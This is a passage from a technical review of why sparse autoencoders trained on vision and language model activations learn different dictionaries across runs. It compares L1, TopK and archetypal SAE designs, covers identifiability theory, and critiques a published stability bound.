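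| Atoms | Active atoms per token (approx.) | SAE with L1 penalty | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 3,072 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 6,144 | 32 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 6,144 | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 12,288 | 32 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 12,288 | 64 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 12,288 | 128 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Larger dictionaries agree less between runs in every comparison but one, where the score for TopK with 128 active atoms rises slightly from 0.65 to 0.68 before it falls. A larger dictionary may still keep the atoms that a smaller one finds reliably, while the atoms it adds may be mostly specific to one run. Multiplying each score by the number of atoms gives the total matched similarity, which for TopK with 32 active atoms rises from about 2,460 to 4,490 to 5,900 as the dictionary grows. The last doubling adds 6,144 atoms but only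 about 1,410 to the total, or 0.23 per added atom, not far above the chance level of 0.16.

In the largest L1 dictionary with 128 active atoms, about 4,000 of the 12,288 atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 with their matched atoms in the other runs. Choi and colleagues found that, for most standard designs, the number of such atoms grew slowly or levelled off as the dictionary grew, particularly on vision models.

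The effect of sparsity depends on the size of the dictionary. With 3,072 atoms, going from 32 to 128 active atoms lowers the TopK score from 0.80 to 0.65. With 12,288 atoms, the same increase raises the score from 0.48 to 0.56, with a peak of 0.60 at an intermediate number of active atoms. Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M that more active features meant less overlap, but the CLIP results show that this is not a general rule.

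Better reconstruction does not have to reduce stability, although the two traded off on DINOv2. On CLIP, all nine TopK settings explained between 93% and 96% of the variance, while agreement between runs ranged from 0.48 to 0.80.

Stability also depends on the vision model. With 3,072 atoms and 32 active, TopK scored 0.90 on DINOv2 and 0.80 on CLIP. Fel and colleagues measured a much lower 0.54 on DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. The most obvious difference between the two DINOv2 results is sparsity. Fel and colleagues' codes were 90% zeros over 2,000 atoms, which leaves 200 active atoms per token, about six times as many as 32. In small dictionaries on CLIP, more active atoms made TopK less stable. The two groups also trained for different lengths of time, so sparsity may not explain the whole gap. The finding that half the concepts change between runs applies to one setting, and a sparser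 TopK SAE on the same vision model can be much more stable.

Language models show the same problem at a larger scale. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. That figure comes from their strict test, so it is not directly comparable with the mean cosines for vision models.

### Whether L1 or TopK is more stable

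Researchers who study language models disagree about which SAE design is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, while their standard L1 SAEs scored 0.47 and 0.57.

The two comparisons differ in how they handled sparsity and in what they measured. Song and colleagues tried several settings of each design and kept the one with the highest agreement, so they did not compare the designs at equal sparsity. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK setting was the sparsest they tried, with 20 active features, and the best L1 setting had the strongest penalty they tried. Either design might have scored higher outside the range they searched. Their L1 dictionaries also contained many features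 that almost never fired, which lowered the average. Paulo and Belrose controlled for sparsity but measured the share of features that pass their strict test.

Results also conflict for JumpReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues found it more stable than TopK, but Song and colleagues measured 0.49 for JumpReLU on Pythia-160M, far below TopK, and 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B, close to TopK.

Vision results fall on both sides. L1 was clearly ahead in the DINOv2 experiment of Fel and colleagues, by 0.710 to 0.542. On CLIP, TopK was ahead in seven of the nine settings. These results look contradictory until one sorts them by the share of the dictionary that is active on a typical token:

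| Share of atoms active | Vision model and source | L1 score minus TopK score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | DINOv2, Fel and colleagues | +0.17 |
| 4.2% | CLIP, Choi and colleagues | +0.12 |
| 2.1% | CLIP and DINOv2, Choi and colleagues | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| 1.0% | CLIP and DINOv2, Choi and colleagues | −0.11 to −0.04 |
| 0.5% | CLIP, Choi and colleagues | −0.21 to −0.13 |
| 0.3% | CLIP, Choi and colleagues | −0.15 |

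L1 is more stable when a large share of the dictionary is active, TopK is more stable when the share is small, and the two are about equal near 2%. Neither group set out to test this, and the top two rows each come from a single setting. But the pattern holds across two vision models and two independent sets of experiments, so it is a better guide than a general ranking of the designs.

It also fits the results of Song and colleagues, whose best TopK SAEs had about 0.1% of their features active. It fits those of Paulo and Belrose less well. Their dictionaries had 36 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, or about 27,600 for GPT-2. Two per cent of that would be more than 550 active features, far more than a TopK SAE normally uses. Yet L1 did better than TopK in their results, so the language-model dispute remains open.

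### The amount of training data

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs on the language model Pythia-160M grew with training time. The three vision studies used very different amounts of data, but none varied the amount on its own. Comparing them suggests that training length is not decisive. Fel and colleagues made 50 passes through ImageNet and got 0.54 for TopK on DINOv2, while Choi and colleagues made one pass and got 0.90 with sparser codes.

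The most systematic study of data quantity covers only language models. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that passed the strict test rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For an L1 SAE, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%.

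Reconstruction came close to the reference much sooner, often by 25 million tokens. A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may stop while the atoms are still changing. Even at 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK features had some relation to the reference. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of them, but few of these pairs were similar enough to pass the similarity threshold.

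These percentages probably overstate how much independent runs would share. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched L1 features, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2,782 and 1,507). With many thousands of features, this would be very unlikely if the two SAEs had started from different random weights. They most likely started from the same weights, which alone can keep features alike.

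## Why training runs end in different dictionaries

Two runs of the same recipe minimise the same loss on activations from the same vision model. They could still end in different dictionaries because many dictionaries fit the activations equally well, because training misses a dictionary that is better than the rest, or because atoms drift in directions that few activations constrain. All three explanations could be partly true, but the remedies differ. Better training could help if runs are missing a better dictionary, but it would not make them agree if many dictionaries fit equally well.

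### Ties between dictionaries

Suppose the activations lie in a plane, spread evenly in all directions around the offset $b$. Dictionary A has atoms at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and dictionary B has atoms at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. In either dictionary, every activation lies between two neighbouring atoms, which are perpendicular, so the dictionary can reconstruct it exactly with two nonnegative coefficients.

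For example, an activation of length 1 at 30 degrees has coefficients 0.87 and 0.50 in A, and 0.97 and 0.26 in B. The L1 norm of the coefficients is lower in B for this activation and lower in A for others, but averaged over all directions in the plane it is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ for both. With TopK and $k = 1$, both dictionaries leave an average of 18% of the squared length unexplained.

Neither loss favors A over B, yet every atom of A is 45 degrees from its match in B, so the stability score is 0.707. That is just above 0.7, the usual threshold for counting an atom as recurring, so the two dictionaries would count as the same. Disagreement can be worse in more dimensions. With evenly spread activations and two opposite atoms along each axis, a rotation can lower the cosine between every pair of matched atoms to 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.25 in sixteen.

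The tie between A and B depends on the activations being evenly spread. If the activations all lay along A's four atoms, A would need one atom to represent each one and B would need two, so a preference for sparse codes would select A.

An SAE's loss can ignore differences that matter to a person reading the features. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling an image's patches along with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. A dictionary with one atom for a whole lawn therefore has the same loss as one that splits the lawn into scattered fragments, if both reconstruct equally well with equally sparse codes.

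Adding a term to the loss that takes neighbouring patches into account improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. The synthetic concepts were designed to extend smoothly across neighbouring patches, so the result shows that an ordinary SAE can miss useful spatial information, but not how much of the instability on DINOv2 comes from missing it.

### Unstable atoms in shared subspaces

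The most direct evidence for ties comes from language models. Gerasimov and colleagues studied GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, with the most detailed experiments on GPT-2. They compared stable features, which recurred in nearly every run, with unstable features, which recurred in almost none. In their main setting, about half the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

They first removed randomly chosen features by setting their coefficients to zero. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Even so, removing the unstable features lowered the explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. The effect on GPT-2's next-word predictions followed the same pattern. If unstable features contribute so little to reconstruction, replacing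 one set of them with another can change the loss only slightly.

Gerasimov and colleagues then measured the effective rank of the unstable atoms, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads over. It was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 81% for equally large sets of stable atoms. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms also described a second run's unstable atoms nearly as well as the second run's own main directions did. The runs seem to fill the same region with different atoms, as A and B do in the plane.

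However, the region is so large that some overlap between runs is inevitable. Even a random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of a vector's squared length.

One experiment tested whether a crowded subspace can cause instability, using synthetic activations in 32 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of eight atoms drawn from a set of 100 known ones. Eighty of the 100 pointed in general directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly from every seed. The plane also recurred across runs, but an atom learned from it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

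On GPT-2, the unstable share fell as the number of training tokens rose from 10 million to 10 billion, but it levelled off near 8%. These runs saw the activations in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with an untrained copy, most of the stable features disappeared. This suggests that the structure GPT-2 acquires in training makes some atoms recur.

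They caution that their results do not prove that every unstable feature comes from a tie within a subspace. They did not study vision models, where the low-rank regions could be larger, smaller or absent.

### When sparse data determine the dictionary

Even a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can be free of ties, because sparse activations determine the dictionary if the codes are sparse enough, the atoms are distinct enough and there are enough samples.

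Mathematicians measure distinctness by the spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent (meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero). For a known dictionary, *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the condition

$$\|z\|_0 < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spark}(D).$$

A code $z$ that satisfies this condition is the unique sparsest code for its activation. If another code at least as sparse gave the same activation, the difference between the two codes would combine fewer than spark($D$) atoms to give zero, which the definition of spark rules out.

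In the plane, the atoms at 0 and 180 degrees are dependent, so the spark is 2 and the theorem does not cover even a code with one active atom. In 768 dimensions, the spark can be as high as 769, and atoms in random directions reach this maximum. The theorem then covers codes with up to 384 active atoms, which is more than most SAEs for vision models use. But the condition only rules out exact dependence, so atoms that are almost dependent can satisfy it and still allow two very different codes to produce nearly the same activation.

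An SAE also has to learn the atoms. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that the spark condition and a suitable set of samples determine the dictionary, except for the order and scale of its atoms. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, with an error in the recovered atoms that depends on the noise.

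Such theorems can require an enormous number of samples. One condition in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) requires at least $k + 1$ samples for every possible set of $k$ atoms. With 3,072 atoms and 60 active at a time, there are about $10^{127}$ such sets, whereas an epoch of ImageNet yields about 250 million DINOv2 tokens. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer samples can be enough. The same paper cites results in which roughly $r \log r$ samples (about 5,000 for 768 atoms) suffice to recover $r$ atoms if at most on the order of $\sqrt{r}$ are active at once.

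Even when the data determine a unique dictionary, training may not find it. Choi and colleagues note that methods that alternate between improving the codes and improving the atoms have guarantees, but these assume a starting point close to the true dictionary. SAEs usually start from random atoms.

### A best dictionary that training misses

Nobody knows the true concepts of a real vision model, so we can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. Choi and colleagues therefore generated activations from known atoms. The atoms were random directions in 768 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 60 of them, with coefficients averaging about 1. They trained each SAE with three seeds, for five passes over a million activations, and matched the learned atoms to the true ones.

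They also varied how often each atom appears. In the most unequal setting, an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so with 3,072 atoms the rarest appears in about 0.2% of activations, compared with 2% for every atom in the equal setting. The table gives the mean cosine between learned and true atoms:

| True atoms | TopK, equal | TopK, most unequal | L1, equal | L1, most unequal |
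|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.983 | 0.334 |
| 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.551 | 0.970 | 0.163 |
| 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.445 | 0.777 | 0.181 |
| 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.356 | 0.367 | 0.167 |

TopK recovers the smallest dictionary almost perfectly. With 12,288 atoms of equal frequency, it scores 0.181, not far above the score of about 0.14 that random directions could reach. The L1 design degrades less as the dictionary grows, but it also fails at the largest size.

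Unequal atom frequencies usually make recovery worse, especially for the L1 design. They improve it only for TopK in the two largest dictionaries. When thousands of atoms are equally common, TopK recovers almost none, but a skewed distribution probably makes a few common ones easier to learn.

These failures cannot be explained by several dictionaries fitting the data equally well. The activations are exact sums of true atoms, so the true dictionary could reconstruct them almost perfectly with about 60 active atoms each. With 12,288 atoms of equal frequency, TopK explained only 40% of the variance. ConSDL, which optimises the codes separately for each activation, recovered nearly all the atoms from the same data, so the data were sufficient to identify the dictionary and ordinary SAE training failed to find it.

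Missing the true atoms also makes runs disagree. With 3,072 atoms, the mean matched cosine between TopK runs was 0.97 when frequencies were equal and 0.69 when they were most unequal.

### The cost of a one-pass encoder

Choi and colleagues suspect that the encoder causes training runs to end in different dictionaries. Finding the best code for an activation requires solving an optimisation problem. Doing this separately for hundreds of millions of activations takes a lot of compute, so an SAE learns one encoder that estimates each code in a single pass. The extra error this introduces is called the amortisation gap.

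Overlap between atoms makes it difficult for the encoder to identify the active ones. Suppose each encoder row equals its atom and an activation is the sum of 60 random atoms, each with coefficient 1. An inactive atom's dot product with the activation averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60/768} = 0.28$. Among 3,000 inactive atoms, the largest dot product will be about 1, which is also the average for an active atom. An encoder that keeps the 60 largest values will therefore select some wrong atoms. Full optimisation can correct such mistakes because it adjusts all the coefficients together.

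Training can improve on this simple encoder, but only up to a point. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no encoder with one linear layer and a nonlinearity can recover every sparse code when atoms outnumber dimensions. Because the proof covers even the hardest codes, an encoder could still recover most of the codes that occur in practice. The paper discusses earlier results that show this under assumptions about how the codes are distributed.

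To measure the encoder's error, Choi and colleagues froze each trained dictionary and optimised the codes for it. With 3,072 atoms of equal frequency, the correlation between TopK's codes and the true ones rose from 0.862 to 0.947, and the explained variance rose from 81% to 92%. For the L1 design, the correlation rose from 0.833 to 0.975. So the encoder was making substantial errors even when the atoms were nearly right.

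With 12,288 atoms, optimising TopK's codes left the correlation at 0.023. Good codes cannot compensate for a dictionary that contains almost none of the right atoms. An encoder could still be responsible for such a dictionary, since the updates to each atom during training depend on its codes, and wrong codes would move atoms in wrong directions. ConSDL's success is consistent with this explanation but does not isolate the encoder as the cause, because ConSDL also corrects the shrinkage from the L1 penalty and discourages similar atoms from being active together.

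### Atoms that drift off the data

Fel and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on how gradient descent moves the atoms. With the activations in the rows of $A$, the codes in $Z$ and the atoms in $D$, the reconstruction error $\|A - ZD\|_F^2$ falls fastest when the dictionary moves in the direction

$$\Delta D = Z^\top A - Z^\top Z D.$$

The term $Z^\top A$ pulls each atom towards a sum of the activations that use it, weighted by their coefficients. Fel and colleagues call it the data-anchored term because a sum with nonnegative weights stays within the cone spanned by the data. The term $Z^\top Z D$ depends on the current dictionary and on which atoms are active together. It subtracts what the dictionary already reconstructs, which pushes an atom away from others that are often active with it.

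The current dictionary grew out of random initial atoms, so the subtracted term could carry the influence of the seed through training. Fel and colleagues suggest that this term could dominate when the codes vary enough, making atoms drift away from the data and end up in different places in each run. They found that TopK atoms on DINOv2 were far from individual activations. Their out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which is one minus the average cosine between an atom and its nearest activation, was 0.551 for TopK and 0.060 for the relaxed archetypal SAE.

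This argument is only suggestive. Fel and colleagues did not measure the size of either term during training, and the two are hard to separate. Their sum is $Z^\top(A - ZD)$, the remaining errors weighted by the codes. If training converges and the atoms' lengths are unconstrained, the terms cancel exactly, so neither dominates. The data-anchored term also depends on the seed, because $Z$ comes from an encoder that started with random weights.

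Their own results show that distance from the data need not cause instability. Semi-NMF, which they also trained by gradient descent on reconstruction error, had an OOD score of 0.430 and a stability score of 0.925. The L1 SAE had a similar OOD score, 0.451, but a stability score of 0.710.

Staying close to the data doesn't guarantee that dictionaries agree either. In the plane, activations point in every direction, so dictionaries A and B both have an OOD score of zero even though they differ.

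A dictionary can have a high OOD score even when its atoms are correct. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic data, a typical activation combines 60 true atoms, so its cosine with any one of them is only about $1/\sqrt{60} = 0.13$. The correct dictionary therefore lies far from most individual activations.

### Telling the explanations apart

Runs may end in different dictionaries because several dictionaries tie for the lowest reconstruction error, or because some runs miss a better dictionary. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could take the dictionaries from several runs, optimise the codes for each at the same sparsity and compare the reconstruction errors on new activations. Clearly unequal errors would mean that some runs had missed a better dictionary. Equal errors would suggest a tie, although all the runs could have missed the same better solution.

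The existing results on CLIP look more like a tie than the synthetic failures do. Choi and colleagues' TopK SAEs reconstructed CLIP activations about as well as ConSDL did, although the TopK runs agreed less with each other. In the synthetic test with 3,072 atoms of equal frequency, TopK explained 81% of the variance and ConSDL nearly all of it. But rare concepts add little to explained variance, so a dictionary that captured many more of them correctly might score only slightly higher.

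Researchers could also gradually rotate each atom of one run towards its match in another, optimising the codes at every step. In the plane, the average error stays the same throughout the rotation from A to B. If it also stayed the same between two real dictionaries, that would be good evidence for a tie of this kind. A rise in error partway through would mean that the runs had settled in separate optima, which might or might not be equally good.

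Testing whether drift causes instability requires scores for individual atoms, which Fel and colleagues' averages over whole dictionaries don't provide. If drift is the cause, the atoms farthest from the data should be the ones that fail to recur, even among atoms that are active equally often. Tracking the two gradient terms during training would also show whether the term that depends on the current dictionary is ever large enough to matter.

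For CLIP, there is evidence that the training method causes part of the disagreement between runs. ConSDL's largest dictionaries scored 0.78 for agreement, while TopK's scored 0.56. ConSDL penalizes similar atoms, and that penalty alone might have made runs end in the same one of several equally good dictionaries. But a version without the penalty also scored 0.78 after Choi and colleagues removed its duplicate atoms.

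ConSDL's runs still agree less on CLIP activations than on synthetic data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, that those concepts may vary more in frequency, or that the activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. In that last case, the uniqueness theorems do not apply, and different dictionaries might fit equally well even with a perfect training method.

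## Tying atoms to the convex hull of the data

If runs disagree because their atoms drift away from the data, one remedy is to keep the atoms close to it. In the archetypal SAE proposed by Fel and colleagues, every atom must be a weighted average of activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the activations. For points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

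### Archetypal analysis

The idea of tying atoms to the convex hull of the data comes from a statistical method that describes a dataset by a few pure types. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, trace the method to computer models of ozone in the lower atmosphere, which could take 24 hours to simulate a single day. A typical project had time to simulate only a few days, so researchers had to choose days that could represent all the others.

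Their method looks for $p$ archetypes $z_1, \dots, z_p$ in a set of data points $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Each archetype is a weighted average of data points, and a weighted average of archetypes approximates each data point:

$$z_k = \sum_j \beta_{kj}\, x_j, \qquad x_i \approx \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, z_k.$$

All the weights are nonnegative. The $\beta$ weights sum to one for each archetype, and the $\alpha$ weights sum to one for each data point. Subject to these constraints, the method minimises the total squared error of the approximations.

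PCA has neither constraint. Applied to six head measurements from 200 Swiss soldiers, it produced patterns no head could have, some with a negative distance between two points. An archetype is an average of real heads, so its distances can't be negative.

Archetypes tend to be extreme. In 330 days of air-pollution data from Los Angeles, for example, one archetype was a hot summer day with ozone in the 92nd percentile. If there is more than one archetype, but fewer than the number of data points on the boundary of the hull, at least one best solution has all of them on that boundary. This is because an archetype inside the hull can be moved directly away from another archetype until it reaches the boundary. The region that the archetypes can represent then contains the old region, so no data point is approximated worse. However, outliers can strongly affect the result.

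The constraints also did not guarantee that separate runs would agree. Cutler and Breiman tried 500 random starts on each of three datasets. With two archetypes, every start reached the best solution. With five, 45% to 76% of the starts ended in a worse solution, depending on the dataset. The datasets had at most 330 points, so Cutler and Breiman could rerun the method and keep the best result. That is much harder with thousands of atoms and hundreds of millions of activations.

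### Keeping one of the two constraints

With the activations again in the rows of $A$, Fel and colleagues define the dictionary as

$$D = WA, \qquad W \ge 0, \qquad \text{each row of } W \text{ sums to } 1.$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per atom and one column per activation. Training adjusts $W$ instead of adjusting the atoms directly. The rest of the SAE stays the same, so this dictionary works with TopK, JumpReLU or any other design. The result is called an archetypal SAE, or A-SAE.

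In the blog post *Archetypal SAEs*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) attribute the improved stability to building atoms from real data points, which keeps them out of arbitrary parts of the space. They also worry that directions unrelated to the data might not activate anything meaningful in the vision model.

An A-SAE keeps Cutler and Breiman's constraint on the archetypes but relaxes the one on the codes, whose coefficients must be nonnegative but can have any sum. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) lists the same two constraints for convex NMF, so an A-SAE is close to convex NMF with a learned encoder and a limit on the number of active atoms.

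Without the second constraint, the position of the origin matters. In classical archetypal analysis, the weights sum to one, so subtracting a vector $\mu$ from every data point also subtracts $\mu$ from the archetypes and the approximations. The best weights therefore stay the same, as Alcacer and colleagues note. In an A-SAE, subtracting $\mu$ from the atoms subtracts $\mu$ times the sum of the coefficients from the reconstruction. Unless that sum is one, the shifted atoms no longer fit the shifted activation, and the SAE needs a different solution.

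Dropping the constraint also removes the pressure that drives archetypes to the boundary, because an SAE can use a larger coefficient instead of a longer atom. Alcacer and colleagues point out that the hull limits where atoms can lie but does not push them outwards, so they need not be extreme examples.

### The version that researchers can train

For DINOv2, with 3,840 atoms and 250 million tokens, $W$ would have nearly a trillion entries. Fel and colleagues make the method practical by replacing the activations with a much smaller set of points:

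1. **Choose the candidates.** The k-means algorithm divides the activations into 32,000 clusters. The average of each cluster, its centroid, becomes one row of a matrix $C$, which stays fixed from then on.
2. **Initialise the dictionary.** $W$ starts as an identity matrix, with a single 1 in each row, so atom 1 starts as centroid 1, atom 2 as centroid 2, and so on. The encoder starts from random weights.
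3. **Update and repair the weights.** Gradient descent updates $W$ along with the encoder. An update can make entries negative or change the row sums, so a ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and the code then divides each row by its sum.
4. **Add a small residual.** The relaxed version, RA-SAE, uses $D = WC + \Lambda$. The matrix $\Lambda$ has one row per atom and starts at zero. Whenever a row becomes longer than a chosen limit $\delta$, the code shrinks it back to length $\delta$.

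For example, suppose there are three centroids and an update leaves an atom with weights $(0.9, 0.3, -0.2)$. The ReLU turns these into $(0.9, 0.3, 0)$, which sum to 1.2, and dividing by 1.2 gives $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$. The atom now lies a quarter of the way from the first centroid to the second. The third centroid can contribute to the atom again if a later update makes its weight positive.

Each atom is a weighted average of centroids, and each centroid is an average of activations, so the atoms stay in the convex hull of the original data. If $C$ contained all the corners of that hull, leaving out the other points would not shrink it. But k-means tends to leave out the corners, because averaging a cluster produces a point inside it.

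Fel and colleagues also tried choosing outliers, points on the edge of the dense region, and the corners of the hull after reducing the data to ten dimensions. On DINOv2, k-means worked best. Keeping all the corners of the hull in the original space would have removed few points, because in hundreds of dimensions nearly every point of a rounded cloud is a corner.

The constraint limits where atoms can go, but it does not reduce the number of parameters to learn. Even with 32,000 centroids, $W$ has about 123 million entries for 3,840 atoms, compared with 2.9 million for an ordinary dictionary of that size.

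### What δ changes

Because centroids lie inside their clusters, their convex hull is smaller than that of the activations. The residual $\Lambda$ lets atoms move a little outside the centroids' hull. With $\delta = 0$, the method is an A-SAE, and as $\delta$ grows, it approaches an ordinary SAE. On DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that a suitable $\delta$ brought reconstruction close to that of an unconstrained TopK SAE while the stability score stayed high.

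How much freedom a given $\delta$ allows depends on the length of the atom. A residual of length $\delta$ can turn an atom of length $\ell$ by at most the angle $\theta$ with

$$\sin\theta = \frac{\delta}{\ell} \qquad (\ell > \delta).$$

If every coordinate has unit variance, a typical DINOv2 activation has a length of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$. With $\delta = 1$, an atom of that length can turn by only 2 degrees, while an atom of length 5 can turn by nearly 12 degrees. If the average of centroids is shorter than $\delta$, the residual can turn the atom in any direction. The same $\delta$ can therefore constrain atoms less on one dataset than on another.

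The paper and its published code also define $\delta$ differently. The paper's formula limits the squared length of the residual, while the code limits the length itself. If the formula applies to each atom separately, the two limits agree at $\delta = 1$, but at $\delta = 0.01$ the formula allows a residual ten times as long as the code does.

Alcacer and colleagues describe an older relaxation of archetypal analysis, which lets an archetype's weights sum to anything between $1 - \delta$ and $1 + \delta$. This changes the archetype's length but not its direction. The code library for archetypal sparse autoencoders has a similar option in addition to the residual. According to the Kempner Institute's documentation, *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary*, a trainable positive multiplier scales the dictionary by default. Atoms can then leave the hull by growing along their own directions. The Kempner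 Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)* recommends switching the multiplier off to keep atoms closer to the hull.

### Reported results on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues included an RA-SAE in their DINOv2 comparison. They built it on a TopK SAE, so the TopK column shows the effect of replacing an ordinary dictionary with an archetypal one:

| Measure | TopK SAE | Convex NMF | RA-SAE |
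|---|---|---|---|
| Stability score | 0.542 | 0.933 | 0.927 |
| Variance explained ($R^2$) | 89.52% | 55.48% | 89.34% |
| OOD score (distance from real data) | 0.551 | 0.087 | 0.060 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 6.65 | 5.89 |
| Effective rank | 372 | 289 | 310 |
| Negative interference | 135.7 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The RA-SAE is nearly as stable as convex NMF and reconstructs nearly as well as TopK, explaining only 0.18 percentage points less variance. Fel and colleagues report the same advantage on other vision models and at other sparsity levels, along with gains on two benchmarks that compare the atoms with known concepts.

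Its atoms are also much closer to real activations. Their cosine with the nearest activation averages 0.94, compared with 0.449 for TopK. An atom can lie in the hull without being this close to any activation. For example, the average of ten perpendicular activations of equal length lies in the hull, but its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, which gives an OOD score of 0.68 if no other activation is closer.

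Fel and colleagues prove that if an atom mixes only perpendicular data points of unit length, its OOD score is at most one minus its largest weight. An atom with 94% of its weight on one point would score at most 0.06. Real activations are not perpendicular, so the bound does not strictly apply. But it suggests that the low score comes from atoms staying close to single centroids, even though the hull would also have allowed broad mixtures.

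The stable rank differs even more. The RA-SAE's dictionary has a stable rank of 5.89, so one direction holds about 17% of its squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Fel and colleagues interpret a low stable rank as a sign of structure that could reveal higher-level concepts. It could also mean that many atoms share the same offset, which would raise the cosine between unrelated atoms.

As with semi-NMF, though, the shared direction cannot explain most of the stability score of 0.927, because it could raise the chance level only to about 0.35.

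Negative interference measures how often features are active together while their atoms point in partly opposite directions and so cancel each other. It is close to zero in the RA-SAE. With 200 of 2,000 atoms active on each token, a dictionary with atoms spread evenly around the origin would normally have many such conflicts. The low value suggests that the RA-SAE's atoms rarely oppose one another, which is expected if the mean was not subtracted from the data. However, training could also have kept opposing atoms from being active together.

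### The stability bound

Fel and colleagues offer a proposition in support of the claim that the hull makes dictionaries stable. Take two data matrices $A$ and $A'$ whose difference has a norm of at most $\varepsilon$, and dictionaries $D = WA$ and $D' = W'A'$ with $k$ atoms each. Then

$$\|D - D'\|_F \le \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min\big(\|A\|_F,\ \|A'\|_F\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

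The first term covers changes in the data. If two runs used the same weights $W$, a small change in the activations would change the dictionary only slightly, because averaging cannot magnify it. The second term covers differences in the weights, which can arise when the runs use different seeds.

Suppose that the data are identical, so that $\varepsilon = 0$. The bound becomes $2\sqrt{k}\,\|A\|_F$. The triangle inequality gives the same result for any two archetypal dictionaries, even if someone picks their weights at random:

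$$\|D - D'\|_F \le \|D\|_F + \|D'\|_F \le \sqrt{k}\,\|A\|_F + \sqrt{k}\,\|A\|_F.$$

The proposition therefore says nothing about whether training from different seeds leads to similar dictionaries.

If every activation has length 1, no average of activations can be longer than 1. Two dictionaries of 2,000 atoms are then at most $2\sqrt{2000} \approx 89$ apart, which happens when every atom in one is the exact opposite of its partner in the other. The proposition's bound is far larger, so it would hold even if every atom reversed between runs. For 250 million activations, $\|A\|_F$ is about 15,800, which gives a bound of 1.4 million. Using 32,000 centroids in place of the activations still gives a bound of 16,000.

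Ordinary SAEs usually hold their atoms at unit length, which alone guarantees a distance of at most $2\sqrt{k}$, although Fel and colleagues say that ordinary SAEs have no bound as simple as the one above.

A second proposition is that the rank of an archetypal dictionary cannot exceed the rank of the data. This keeps atoms out of dimensions where the data do not vary. If the activations span all 768 dimensions, however, the bound is 768, the maximum for any dictionary in that space. The bound does not explain why the RA-SAE's stable rank is so low.

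### The hull before and after centring

A hull can still force dictionaries to agree if it lies far enough from the origin. Consider three activations in a plane, $(4, 1)$, $(4, -1)$ and $(6, 0)$. Their hull is a triangle to the right of the origin. Seen from the origin, its widest angle is the one between $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$, whose cosine is

$$\frac{4 \times 4 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{17} \times \sqrt{17}} = \frac{15}{17} \approx 0.88.$$

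Any two atoms in the triangle have a cosine of at least 0.88, so an archetypal dictionary for these data would have a stability score of at least 0.88 with any seed, even without training.

Centring the data by subtracting their mean, $(14/3, 0)$, moves the points to $(-2/3, 1)$, $(-2/3, -1)$ and $(4/3, 0)$. The triangle keeps its shape but now contains the origin. A ray from the origin in any direction therefore passes through part of the hull, so an atom can point in any direction.

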